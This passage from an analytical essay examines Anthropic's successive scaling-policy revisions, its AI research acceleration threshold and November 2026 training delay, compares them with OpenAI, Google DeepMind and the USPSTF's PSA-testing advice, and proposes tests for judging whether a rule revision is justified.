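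Karnofsky's account of the pressure also supports the critics. A commitment made in advance is most useful when the company later has strong reasons to break it. If those reasons were distorting its judgments, Anthropic could have kept the required pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would presumably answer that a pause by Anthropic alone could be harmful even if the judgment were correct. The dispute is therefore again about what rivals would do during a pause.

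Williams and Freund add that a company with this view should push harder for regulation that binds everyone, and they think Anthropic has done less than its own argument implies it should. They also suggest commitments that would not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for the goals in its roadmap or board approval before releasing especially capable models.

### Four more versions and a delay

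Some of the later changes look minor but affect when the AI research threshold is met. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that AI capabilities as a whole had to improve twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this would require making researchers roughly four to nine times as fast at the outset, because progress also depends on computing power. The reading Anthropic ruled out would therefore have set a much lower threshold, although the company said it was only clarifying its original meaning.

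Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI doubles the pace of research but other sources of progress slow down, so that capabilities improve no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture AI progress that reinforces itself and accelerates. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The August Risk Report assessed models and activities as of July 15, a week after the change took effect.

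According to Zinner, that report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Outsiders also have trouble checking the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

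By November 10, Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold, based on expected progress, but it was still evaluating what this implied. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. This wait is a trial, and is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended for the industry. He said the company might lengthen it over time.

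According to Amodei, the delay was not a response to an incident, and it gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

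Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing down, and proposes laws that would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. The announced delay weakens the claim that a leading company can never slow down. It doesn't show that the old commitment would have worked, because Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay and can end it when satisfied. Two days later, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so the delay was not yet part of that policy. Anthropic had promised in an October roadmap to release a broader policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

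### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but Anthropic's two largest rivals had already made theirs partly conditional. When OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI also cut the number of risk levels from four to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a source of catastrophic risk.

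Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, was its first revision after Anthropic's rewrite, and it made the framework stricter. One revision is little evidence of how companies influence each other's frameworks, but it doesn't fit the fear that everyone would immediately loosen their rules.

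### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A convenient revision can still be correct, and motives are hard to check. Outsiders can check what the reviser published and when. Three tests seem useful:

- The reviser names new evidence, and explains how it changes the earlier conclusion.
- The reviser applies the old and new rules to the same case and publishes both results.
- The reviser gives its reasons before it knows which result the new rule will produce.

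The 2018 change in the advice on PSA testing easily passes the first test. The panel cited evidence that had appeared or changed since 2012, including longer follow-up of the European trial, ProtecT's results and the wider use of active surveillance. On the second test, the panel used the same basic grading method, so the change from D to C came from a new judgment of the benefits and harms, not a lower standard for a C. Readers can compare the 2012 and 2018 figures to see what changed.

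The panel does less well on the third test. It published its research questions before the evidence review, but the main trial results were already public, so its members could guess roughly what the review would find. This matters less than it would for a company, because none of the panel's members stood to gain much from either grade.

New evidence only partly supports Anthropic's rewrite. The company described what it had learned from using the policy, including the ambiguous biology tests and the pressure on its judgments. But it could have made much of the case for the rewrite in 2024, because the difficulty of stopping state hackers was already known and, according to Karnofsky, so were the poor prospects for regulation.

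The rewrite does worst on the second test. Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of the two policies on the same model. For Opus 4.6, the policies would have given similar answers, since the company had decided that the model was below even the lower research threshold. The difference appeared in November, less than nine months after the rewrite, when Anthropic met a similar threshold in version 3.4. The new policy called for security research, complete logs and alignment assessments. Meeting the old AI R&D-5 threshold was generally understood to require protection from state hackers, with a pause if that protection wasn't ready. The two thresholds aren't defined identically, but the rewrite removed the old consequence before the company reached the point where it would probably have applied.

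Anthropic published its reasons months before the November decision, which counts in its favor on the third test. But it already knew that the lower research threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. The later decision that the threshold had been met is some evidence of good faith, because a company that only wanted to avoid its own rule could have kept arguing about the 1.97 figure.

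Anthropic could fix the second failure with little work by adding a page to each Risk Report on what version 2.2 would have required for the same models. Readers could then see how much the rewrite changed in practice, and in which cases the old rule would have called for a pause that now looks unnecessary.

### Years against months

The USPSTF issued its PSA advice in 2008, 2012 and 2018, an average of five years apart. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, about one every four months.

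Slow revision left American men with outdated advice. The European trial's 13-year results appeared in 2014 and ProtecT's ten-year results in 2016, but the D grade remained until May 2018. An AI developer that took four years to respond to new evidence would apply a rule written for chatbots to systems that can carry out long projects on their own.

Fast revision makes it hard to learn whether a rule works. Researchers could study the effects of the 2012 advice because it stayed in place long enough for rates of testing, biopsy and diagnosis to change. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force for only 27 days, which was too short for a similar study. Frequent changes also let a company adjust a rule just before it applies, as Anthropic did eight days before releasing Opus 4.

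Safeguards can change more often than thresholds. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier after two months of use without changing the threshold that required it. A developer could keep revising its safeguards that quickly, tighten a threshold at any time, and loosen one only on a fixed date each year. A badly worded threshold might then cause needless delays for up to a year, but the developer could no longer loosen a threshold because a particular model was about to cross it.
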